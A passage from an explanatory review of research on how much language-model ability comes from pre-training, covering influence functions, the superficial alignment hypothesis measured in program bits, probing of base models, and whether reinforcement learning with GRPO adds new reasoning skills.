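Despite these errors, GPT-4 was probably doing more than repeating text, since it is unlikely to have seen all of these messages in coded form. It may have decoded each message imperfectly and filled the gaps with likely words. This would improve its accuracy on ordinary sentences but cause errors when the answer was unusual.

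A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. It also used more tokens to reach unlikely answers.

The effect of task frequency almost disappeared in the first tests of o1-preview. For instance, the model scored 100 per cent when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent when using the second letters. A difference can be hard to detect when scores are this high, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", the model was clearly better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. Training for reasoning had reduced the influence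 of common text but had not eliminated it.

Current models are much stronger than o1-preview, so its scores are a poor guide to the current size of these effects. Some sensitivity to familiar forms persisted in the next reasoning models. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 on well-known optimisation problems presented in different ways. R1 mentioned the underlying problem by name about 70 per cent of the time in two of the versions, but both models' accuracy still varied considerably with the presentation.

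### How influence functions work

A direct way to measure a document's effect would be to remove it, train the model again and compare the two models. Doing this for each of several billion documents is impossible, so researchers estimate the effect from the finished model. The usual formula for the influence of a document *z* on an output *f* is

influence = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

- θ stands for all the model's weights.
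- *L*(*z*, θ) is the model's loss on the document, and ∇*L* is its gradient, the list of slopes that show how the loss changes with each weight.
- *f*(θ) is the output of interest, such as the log probability of an answer, and ∇*f* is its gradient. The ᵀ turns this list on its side so that the multiplication gives a single number.
- *H* is the Hessian, a table of how quickly the slopes of the average training loss change as the weights move. If the loss curves steeply, the rest of the corpus holds the weights in place and one document can move them only a little. Multiplying by the inverse, *H*⁻¹, accounts for this.

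Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and must complete "The capital of France is" with either "Paris" or "Lyon". The probability of "Paris" is *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−θ). Eight of its ten training documents have "Paris" and two have "Lyon", so training ends with *p* = 0.8.

If *f* is ln *p*, its slope is 1 − *p*, or 0.2. The loss on a "Paris" document has a slope of −0.2, and the Hessian is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.16. The influence of one "Paris" document is therefore −0.2 × (1/0.16) × (−0.2) = 0.25. The loss on a "Lyon" document has a slope of 0.8, so the influence of one "Lyon" document is −1.

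Each document has a tenth of the total weight, so removing one changes ln *p* by about −0.1 times its influence. Without one "Paris" document, the estimate for *p* is 0.780, and retraining would give 7/9, or 0.778. Without one "Lyon" document, the estimate is 0.884, and retraining would give 8/9, or 0.889.

The formula is less reliable for large neural networks. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop before then. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so developers approximate it. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats the layers as independent and breaks each layer's part of the Hessian into smaller matrices. Its scores are best understood as estimates of how the trained model would change if a document were given slightly more weight, which may differ from the effect of retraining without that document.

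### Facts and methods in Command R

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to compare how models answer factual questions with how they do simple mathematics. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and gave each one 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, and each model could reliably solve the types it was given.

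Ranking a whole corpus for a single question takes about as much computation as pre-training. The researchers therefore sampled 5 million passages of 512 tokens each (about 2.5 billion tokens) and ranked them by influence on each of the models' answers. They then searched the top 500 passages for the answer.

For the smaller model, Ruis and colleagues found the answer in the top 500 passages for 55 per cent of the factual questions and 7.4 per cent of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. They think the larger model's factual result was lower because its questions were more obscure. The sample did contain some answers to the reasoning questions. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found the result of at least one step in passages outside the top 500.

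Passages that showed a method did rank highly. An explanation of how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematics, appeared in the top 100 passages for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in *y* by the difference in *x*. A passage that was influential for one question also tended to be influential for others of the same type with different numbers, whereas most factual questions had separate sets of influential passages.

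Some of this overlap came from how the models laid out their working. To check whether the questions' wording explained the rest, the researchers repeated the experiment with similar-looking questions that required no reasoning, and the overlap mostly disappeared.

Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned general procedures from pre-training. But their sample may have missed the passages that mattered most for reasoning if those passages were very rare, though they consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also took the answers from fine-tuned versions of the models without calculating the influence of the fine-tuning data, so the study cannot show how much fine-tuning contributed.

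### What later tests changed

Experiments published in October 2026 weaken one part of this argument. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. EK-FAC ranked the correct document first 70 per cent of the time when there was one document per fact, but when there were 50, only 45 per cent of its top 50 were correct. An ordinary word search did well throughout, helped by the functions' distinctive names.

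A main cause is that a token the model already predicts confidently has almost no effect on the weights, as in ordinary training. A document that states a fact the model already predicts well therefore gets a low score, even if the model learned the fact from that document. Yu and colleagues used a different loss that removes this effect and scored each document only by its most relevant tokens. Together, these changes added 35 to 72 percentage points to the share of correct documents found.

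Yu and colleagues did not test the Command R models, but those models probably predicted the result of a calculation such as 7 − 4 very confidently. The low rank of passages containing such calculations is therefore weak evidence that the models had not learned from them. The same problem should affect well-known facts, yet passages containing the answers to factual questions often ranked highly. The problem also does not weaken the evidence that passages explaining a method were influential.

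For facts, the later evidence is more mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on facts that their model learned only when the relevant sentences were in its corpus. At most 26 per cent of the ten top-ranked sentences named both entities in the fact when the corpus was Wikipedia, and at most 35 per cent did when it was a collection of openly licensed text. With one of the methods on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top sentences named only one entity. Many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which ranked highly partly because of how the researchers adjusted for length. Ruis and colleagues had looked for at least one answer among 500 much longer passages, so the results are compatible. But factual answers may depend less on documents that state the fact than the earlier study suggested.

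The strongest support for learning from related text comes from research on grammar. Dai, Zhou and colleagues studied 15 grammatical patterns in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026). One pattern makes "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" correct and the same sentence with "herself" incorrect. For each pattern, they ranked the sentences in a Wikipedia corpus by influence, excluded those that contained the pattern, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest. They then retrained the model and tested it on new sentences.

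Removing the sentences selected for a pattern lowered accuracy on it by a median of about 12 points more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The drop was larger than with random removal for all 15 patterns in each of five models. Removing the sentences selected for a different pattern lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so the method had not simply chosen generally useful sentences. Removing sentences with similar vocabulary also lowered accuracy less. The models had learned these patterns partly from sentences with a related structure, much as Command R appears to have learned to calculate slopes from explanations that used other numbers. However, the models had only about 67 million weights, and nobody has repeated the Command R study with retraining at full scale.

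*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data and found that difficult code examples helped with mathematics. This fits the high rank of code in the Command R study, but the finding concerns a later stage of training. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that one kind of method gives an incomplete view, and that someone could choose whichever method supports their preferred account of a model's sources.

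Searches and influence functions need the training corpus, and influence functions also need the model's weights. Ruis and colleagues could use Cohere's private data because many of them worked there, but a developer who builds on a closed model usually has access to neither the data nor the weights. The tests by McCoy and colleagues need only the model's answers, so developers can adapt them to their own products. For example, a developer whose product converts units could compare its accuracy on familiar conversions and on invented ones that require the same arithmetic.

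## How much must be added to a pre-trained model

The Command R study could not separate what the models had learned in pre-training from what fine-tuning had added. Another approach is to start with a base model and measure how much must be added to bring out an ability. If a short prompt is enough, most of the ability must already have been in the model.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

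Zhou and colleagues argued in *LIMA* (2023) that a base model needs very little further training. According to their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and later training teaches it which formats to use with people. "Alignment" here means any training that turns a base model into an assistant.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, describe three kinds of evidence for this view:

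- **Few examples.** Zhou and colleagues made a base model good at following instructions with 1,000 examples.
- **Few changed weights.** The weights that LoRA adds often number less than 1 per cent of those already in the model.
- **Prompting alone.** Lin and colleagues changed no weights at all and wrote a prompt that made a base model follow instructions.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx objected in 2024 that a model which already had the capabilities should reach its best performance after a little fine-tuning. They found that many tasks required a great deal. Both sides' results can be right. Suppose 1,000 examples raise a model's score from 5 to 60 per cent, and another 100,000 raise it to 75. Whether the adaptation seems superficial depends on whether someone cares about the first 55 points or needs the last 15. The original hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely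 enough to settle the question.

### Measuring the addition in bits

A thousand examples, a million added weights and a page of prompt are hard to compare. Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert them all into the length of a computer program. They define a task as a set of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of a task at a target score δ is then

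*C*(task, δ) = length of the shortest program whose average score is at least δ

A second quantity, *C*(task, δ | model), is the shortest length when the program can also read a model's weights, which do not count towards its length. The difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

*I*(task, δ; model) = *C*(task, δ) − *C*(task, δ | model)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shortest program that solves 70 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems is 8 billion bits long without access to a model and 4,000 bits long with it. The model then supplies almost all of the information the task requires.

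The idea comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Vergara-Browne and colleagues extend it to tasks with unlimited inputs and to imperfect scores. They call a model (*b*, δ)-adaptable to a task if *C*(task, δ | model) is at most *b*. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex on their own, but a pre-trained model is adaptable to them with a small *b* and a high δ.

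Including the target score partly addresses the objection, because a high score may take more information than a moderate one. But it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose how small *b* or how high δ should be, so they plot the best score found at each program length and don't set a cut-off.

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general. The researchers therefore wrote many programs and measured their lengths, which gives upper limits on the true complexity. Python and its libraries count as part of the machine, so a program's length is that of its own script plus any data or weights stored with it. The programs work in one of three ways:

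- A prompting program stores a compressed prompt and places it before each question.
- A data program stores compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs.
- A weights program stores the added weights from LoRA. The smallest such change to a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights consists of two lists of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number that is 131,072 bits, and a model has many such matrices.

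Arithmetic coding with the model's own predictions compresses the prompts and examples, so a worked solution in a familiar style may take only a few hundred bits.

The program's length does not include the work of finding it. To produce LoRA weights for school mathematics, for instance, the researchers trained on 395,000 problems, but only the resulting weights count toward the length. A developer may therefore need a great deal of data and computing to find a very short program.

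### How little was enough

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and both sizes of Olmo 3. For most experiments they used the checkpoint from the end of the first training stage, before mid-training on concentrated mathematics and instructions. This makes their results better evidence about ordinary pre-training than results from a released base model would be.

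On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent without a helpful prompt. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the larger Olmo 3's score to 72.2 per cent. The shortest programs were generally prompting programs, whose script alone takes up 3,704 bits. If this one was too, its compressed prompt took up only about 650 bits, which is far too little to teach arithmetic to a model that could not do it. A program of 151 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4 per cent, and much longer programs brought no substantial improvement.

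The smaller Olmo 3 improved just as easily at translating from English to French. Its score on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference, rose from 22.6 to 34.4 with a program of 3,992 bits. All three models needed more bits to reach their best scores at following precise instructions, such as writing without commas: slightly over 10 million, or 1.25 megabytes. That is still tiny next to the 23.7 terabytes of data in the smaller Olmo 3's first training stage.

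To test whether the fine-tuning examples could have taught these skills to any network, the researchers applied the same methods to models with random weights. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, the smaller Olmo 3 scored at best 1.1 per cent from random weights and 67.6 per cent after pre-training, so its mathematical ability depended on pre-training. The gap was smaller for following instructions (26.6 against 68.5 per cent), probably because even nonsense can satisfy a rule such as avoiding commas.

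These best scores often required much longer programs than the first large gains did. The smaller Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits for its best GSM8K score. SmolLM3 stopped improving only at 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That figure probably overstates what fine-tuning added. Storing 3 billion weights at 16 bits each takes about 6 gigabytes, so the program seems to contain a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. The training problems compress to about 30 million bits. A program that stored them and repeated the fine-tuning should produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long.

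After post-training, both models did well with very short programs, and programs longer than 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) did little better. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training made accessible what pre-training had supplied. But the best scores also rose, with SmolLM3's going from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent on mathematics and from 49.6 to 70.5 per cent on following instructions. The pre-trained checkpoint might reach those scores with a program that wasn't tried, or the later stages may have added something it lacked.

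This comparison favours the later stages. Post-training for both models included the training data for GSM8K and for the test of following instructions. The researchers acknowledge this, and ran two further tasks to separate its effect. If the pre-trained checkpoint was again the one from the first stage, the gap also includes the effect of mid-training, which for SmolLM3 meant another 3.2 trillion tokens. Olmo 3's mathematics scores rose sharply during mid-training.

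No one can calculate *I* for these tasks, because that would require knowing the shortest program that solves them without a model. The experiments therefore show that short additions are enough for high scores, but they only make it plausible that the tasks are complex without a model.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using the same measure to judge whether publishing a model's weights is safe. If access to the weights hardly shortens the program for a dangerous task, publishing them does little to make that task easier. This would quantify the difference O'Brien and colleagues found between suppressed knowledge and knowledge that filtering had kept out.

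Adding new facts is different. Suppose a company wants a model to recall 1,000 randomly chosen eight-digit product codes. Each code takes 26.6 bits to specify, so any program that supplies all of them needs about 26,600 bits, however good the model is. In practice, learning facts by fine-tuning takes far more than this minimum. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) describes learning from small, specialised collections of text after pre-training as "highly data-inefficient". He addresses this by generating varied synthetic text from the source, similar to the reworded biographies that helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models retrieve facts.

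### Base models that fail an expert's questions

Unlike school mathematics and translation, expert analysis of language and literature is uncommon on the web and hard to mark. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models 236 questions written by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. In one question, someone says they need to give "a ton of backstory", and a friend replies "Drop the lore man." A full answer has to explain that "drop" could mean either sharing the story or leaving it out. Experts marked each response from 0 to 2 against an ideal answer.

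The table gives the experts' scores as percentages of the maximum on 222 of the questions:

| Model family | Base model | Post-trained version | Version trained for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 2.5% | 34.9% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.7% | 40.5% | 49.1% (R1) |

In the LALA study, Foster and colleagues conclude that post-training is necessary for expert analysis of language and adds skills "piecemeal". The scores do not establish this, because the base models received one question at a time, with no worked examples and no explanation of the task. A base model continues text, so it may follow an exam question with another exam question. Models tested in much the same way on GSM8K also did badly, but a prompt of a few hundred bytes raised one of them to 72 per cent. The LALA study did not try a comparable prompt, and it gave the base models shorter output limits than their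 post-trained versions.

Blank answers explain very little of the gap. The Ministral base model left 22 of the 236 questions blank, but both base models still scored 2.9 per cent on the questions that every model had answered. The base models' answers rarely contained the analysis that the questions required.

The two post-trained Ministral models show more clearly how much failed output can distort a comparison. In a second run with reworded questions, marked by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the reasoning version scored 19.3 per cent and the ordinary version 27.9, but more than a third of the reasoning version's responses contained no readable answer. Counting only usable responses, the reasoning version scored 29.8 per cent on the questions where it gave at least one, against 28.3 for the ordinary version.

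Foster and colleagues also point to the models' uneven performance. The 17 models averaged 45.3 per cent on logic and 36.9 per cent on questions about texts. Every model scored zero in the first run when asked about Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot. Learning separate skills in post-training could produce this pattern, but so could pre-training on text that covers some kinds of analysis better than others.

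The base models may have been more capable than their answers suggest. Foster and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hu and Levy, in which language models recognised grammatical distinctions more reliably than they answered direct questions about them. Still, an expert's interpretation of a joke or a speech is rarer and longer than the solution to a school problem, and a good prompt might elicit only part of it. A simple test would be to place a few of the benchmark's questions and ideal answers before each new question. Until someone tries this, the near-zero scores are only weak evidence that the base models lacked the ability, though they are good evidence that developers should not put these questions directly to a base model.

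### Information that a model has but does not use

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for an ability without relying on the model's answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared the answers of six base models with those of linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. If a probe can distinguish true statements from false ones but the model cannot do so in its answers, the model has relevant information that it is not using.

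One test used 748 pairs of true and false statements about where cities are, all containing a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock compared the probability that each model gave to "True" and to "False", and summarised the results with a measure from psychology:

*d*′ = √2 × *z*(AUC)

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score for truth than a randomly chosen false one. The function *z* converts a probability to the matching point on a standard normal curve. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 per cent and a *d*′ of 0, while an AUC of 76 per cent gives a *d*′ of about 1. A negative *d*′ means the model tends to rank false statements above true ones. With 748 pairs, the highest possible *d*′ is 4.54.

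| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every base model. But the base version of Apertus, an open Swiss model, ranked the true statement higher only about 27 per cent of the time. After post-training, it made almost no mistakes. The results for the Gemma base models are less certain, because these models gave most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False".

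The base models' errors seem to come from ignoring the word "not". Laubrock trained a probe on statements without negation and applied it to the negated ones. In both OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe ranked false negated statements above true ones, apparently because it was detecting whether the city and the country belonged together. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

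Post-training helped much less on statements about a wider range of facts. It raised the *d*′ of the OLMo 2 base model's answers only from 1.79 to 1.84. The base model's probe reached 2.15, not far above its answers, so there was little unused information to bring out. The negation test is therefore a fairly clear case of elicitation, at least in OLMo 2 and Apertus, whereas performance on the other statements was limited mainly by the information the models had learned.

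Elicitation can still involve changes deep inside a network. To locate them, Laubrock took internal activity from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 and inserted it into the base model at a single layer, only at the tokens of the statement. At layer 12 of 32, this transferred 82 per cent of the improvement. Fine-tuning had thus changed how the model represented the statement, well before it produced an answer. In Apertus, the same procedure transferred at most 23 per cent, and most of the improvement came from changes at the tokens after the statement. Calling such changes "superficial" is misleading if it suggests that only the last step before the answer is different.

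Post-training can also make a judgement worse. In another test, models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two well, but many models' answers were close to chance or below it. Post-training lowered average sensitivity (*d*′) by 0.34, and sensitivity fell in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version. The texts are private, so other researchers cannot repeat this part of the study.

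The successful probes are weaker evidence here than in the negation test, because a classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well. The clues were therefore in the wording. Finding them in a model's activity shows that the model kept information about the wording, but not that it had learned what AI writing looks like.

Laubrock then fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled examples of this judgement. The examples came from news articles:

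| Test texts | Conversations only | With labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | −0.30 | 4.28 |
| Local newspaper passages | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 |

The same number of examples with random labels brought no comparable gain, so the correct labels were responsible. The base model's activity already contained the clues, so the training may have elicited an ability by teaching the model to use them. It may equally have taught the model a new rule about news articles, of a kind that a word-frequency classifier can learn without pre-training. Fine-tuning the same network from random weights, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues did for mathematics, would help distinguish these explanations.

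The chat results suggest that a small addition to a pre-trained model may not bring out the general skill a developer expects. The signs that distinguish AI-written news from human-written news do not work the same way for chat messages, but the fine-tuned model applied the same rule to both. A developer who tested it only on news would have seen a nearly perfect score.

### Image models with frozen features

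Probes have long been a standard test for image models. Researchers freeze a pre-trained network's weights and train only a linear classifier on its features. Saunshi and colleagues' theorem covers this kind of classifier. The usual task is ImageNet, in which the classifier assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 categories.

Oquab and colleagues trained Meta's DINOv2 (2023) on 142 million images without labels or captions. The model learns to produce matching representations for different crops of the same picture and to predict the representations of hidden patches. A linear classifier on the largest version's features reached 86.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 86.2 per cent for the largest OpenCLIP model, which had learned from captioned images. In 2025, Siméoni and colleagues reached 88.4 per cent with DINOv3, which has about 7 billion weights. The best comparison with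 label-trained models is ViT-22B, a Google model with about three times as many weights, which learned from billions of labelled images and reached 89.5 per cent in 2023.

Labels and captions therefore still give a small advantage in naming what a photograph shows. They help less when the classifier has to label every part of a scene. On ADE20K, which tests this, DINOv3 scored 55.9 out of 100. Perception Encoder, a caption-trained model about a point ahead of it on ImageNet, scored 38.9. A caption rarely describes where each object begins and ends, while DINOv3's training rewards features that represent individual patches.

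The image results suggest that self-supervised pre-training can supply most of what a task needs, with two qualifications. First, the linear classifier adds few weights, but it learns them from about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Second, the DINOv2 team selected much of its training set by searching for web images that resembled those in existing collections, including ImageNet. As with Olmo 3, the developers chose the pre-training data with certain tasks in mind.

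A similar test works poorly for language models. In 2025, Chen, Perin and colleagues trained only a model's final linear layer and found that this was not enough for good performance on GSM8K, according to Vergara-Browne and colleagues. Chen, Perin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning for reasoning is more than superficial. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the method on the smaller Olmo 3, it scored lower than other programs of similar length. They see no reason to count knowledge as already present only if it is linearly accessible. An image classifier reads a category from the features once, but solving a mathematics problem takes many tokens, each depending on the ones before it. Changing the last layer does not change the computation in the layers below, whereas even a short prompt can alter the activity in every layer.

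## Whether reinforcement learning adds skills that pre-training did not supply

Short prompts and small amounts of fine-tuning bring out much of what a base model can do, but today's reasoning models are also trained with long runs of reinforcement learning. They score far higher than their base models in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model anything new or only makes it produce a solution on the first attempt that it would previously have found once in a hundred attempts.

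### Learning from answers that a program can check

For mathematics, the checking program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For code, it runs a set of tests. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and nobody marks the steps in between.

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model attempts each problem several times, and every attempt receives an "advantage":

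advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about that problem from the rewards. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call such groups of attempts "zero-advantage groups". If the model solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts, about 15 per cent of groups of eight contain at least one success. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 1,250 does.

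### What many attempts can reveal

To find out what reinforcement learning added, researchers compare the trained model with its base version using pass@*k*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of success on each attempt, its pass@1 is 0.02 and its pass@128 is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 0.92.

The true success rate is unknown, so researchers draw *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones and calculate

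pass@*k* ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, so the fraction is the share of groups of *k* answers that contain no correct answer. Suppose one of ten answers is correct and *k* is 5. Of the 252 groups of five, 126 leave out the correct answer, so the estimate is 0.5. Putting the observed rate of 10 per cent into the simpler formula gives 0.41, and that formula's estimates are too low on average. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

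Raising *k*, the number of attempts per problem, shifts the test from how reliably a model solves a problem to whether it can solve it at all. Even thousands of failures cannot prove that a model is unable to produce a solution, because softmax gives every possible token a probability above zero. An ability therefore counts as "new" if the base model shows it too rarely to be detected in a stated number of attempts.

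Guessing also inflates the score when *k* is high. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 23 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64 per cent chance in 1,024. Code is much harder to get right by luck because it has to pass every test.

### Evidence that training amplifies what is already there

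Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies existing abilities. For mathematics, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, to versions trained directly with reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

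Base models also solved nearly all the AIME problems that their versions trained with reinforcement learning solved. In one run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Training had apparently made the model more likely to use methods that usually worked and less likely to use some that worked only occasionally. Making the trained model's output as varied as the base model's by increasing its randomness reversed only part of the fall in pass@256.

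To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the working for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. The base model had solved 25 such problems in GSM8K, and for 24 of them at least one solution used valid reasoning. The same was true for five out of six of the hardest AIME problems, leaving out one ambiguous case. The samples are small, but the researchers saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing hardly helps.

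They also argue that the base model could already produce the trained model's solutions, because it gave them about the same perplexity as its own likelier answers. The test used only two AIME problems, so it is weak evidence for such a general claim.

By contrast, a Qwen model fine-tuned on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at both low and high *k*. This method, called distillation, can supply solutions that the model being trained would almost never produce itself. Olmo 3 is also trained on worked answers before reinforcement learning, so when a finished reasoning model has skills that its base model lacked, reinforcement learning may not be the reason.

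These comparisons cannot show how much a model learned from ordinary text. The programming experiments started from models already trained with instruction tuning or distillation. The mathematics experiments started from base models, but Qwen's developers have not published the training data.

Rosie Zhao and colleagues addressed this problem in *Echo Chamber* (2025) by controlling the pre-training mixture themselves. According to Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), they found that reinforcement learning concentrated a model's output on patterns from its pre-training data. Changing the mixture changed which patterns reinforcement learning amplified.

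In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They classed a problem as a failure from a single answer, produced by always choosing the likeliest token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. It solved them in 23.5 per cent of single attempts and 60 per cent of the time with four attempts, so they were not far beyond its ability. The finding holds for these problems but is little evidence about much harder ones.

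Du and colleagues also found that a short run of training mainly improved how another small model presented its answers. The share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 17.5 per cent, while the share that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5 to 30.8 per cent, which is within the margin of error. The researchers got a similar effect without training by strengthening a few features inside the original model that respond to things like step breaks and the markers around an answer. A longer run did improve the mathematics, raising accuracy in any format from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent.

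In a further comparison, they gave a base model a few worked examples in the prompt:

| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base model, with examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| After reinforcement learning, no examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |

On school mathematics, the examples improved results almost as much as the training did. On the harder MATH-500 problems, they produced only about a third of the training's gain. Either the training added something there, or a few examples were not enough to bring out what the base model could already do.

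### Evidence that training can build new procedures

Reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems it almost never solved before by making it more reliable at steps it could already do. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and a model has an independent 30 per cent chance of getting each one right. Its chance of solving the whole problem is about six in a million, so 128 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate per step to 90 per cent, the model solves the long problem in about 35 per cent of attempts, without having learned any new step.

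In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested whether models can learn to combine steps. By Qu's account, they taught models individual functions, *f* and *g*, but withheld the combination *f*(*g*(*x*)). The models then learned to combine the functions through reinforcement learning and could use this skill in new settings. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, similarly argues that longer training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling.

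In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) object that Yuan's models had already been through large-scale pre-training, which may have included many combined functions. If it did, the rewards only amplified a pattern the models had already learned. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore trained a small transformer from scratch on an invented grammar, so that they knew everything in its training data.

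The grammar's rules replace a letter with a string, for instance "b" with "dff". In pre-training, the model read chains of single replacements in both directions. During reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to the letter it came from, writing no more than 256 tokens. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter. At the easiest of five levels, undoing one replacement at a time fits within the limit. At the second level, this method takes one step too many, and each later level adds another step, so the model needs shorter methods.

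Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 62.5 per cent of the problems at the easiest level, 18.75 per cent at the next and 6.25 per cent at the third. It solved none of the 32 problems at the top two levels in nearly 33,000 attempts, which suggests an average success rate there below about one in 11,000. After reinforcement learning on only the first three levels, the model solved problems at both of the top two levels within 16 attempts.

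Because the researchers knew all the rules, they could check every step. The first successful solutions mostly undid one replacement at a time. After about 5,000 updates, the model began to merge several valid steps into one. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", it could rewrite "bae" directly as "a". By about update 12,500, merged steps were more common than single ones, and the model was reusing many of them across problems.

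Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts improved it faster at first but soon levelled off. This method copies everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also uses the failures. Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed, and an invalid step appears in one of the successes and five of the six failures. Fine-tuning on the successes would teach the step, whereas GRPO would discourage it because it is more common among the failures.

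Reinforcement learning never reliably produced the shortcuts when reductions rarely followed one another in the pre-training chains. Adding more reductions did not help unless they came in sequence. The model needed experience from pre-training of working through several steps in a row, as well as knowledge of each rule.

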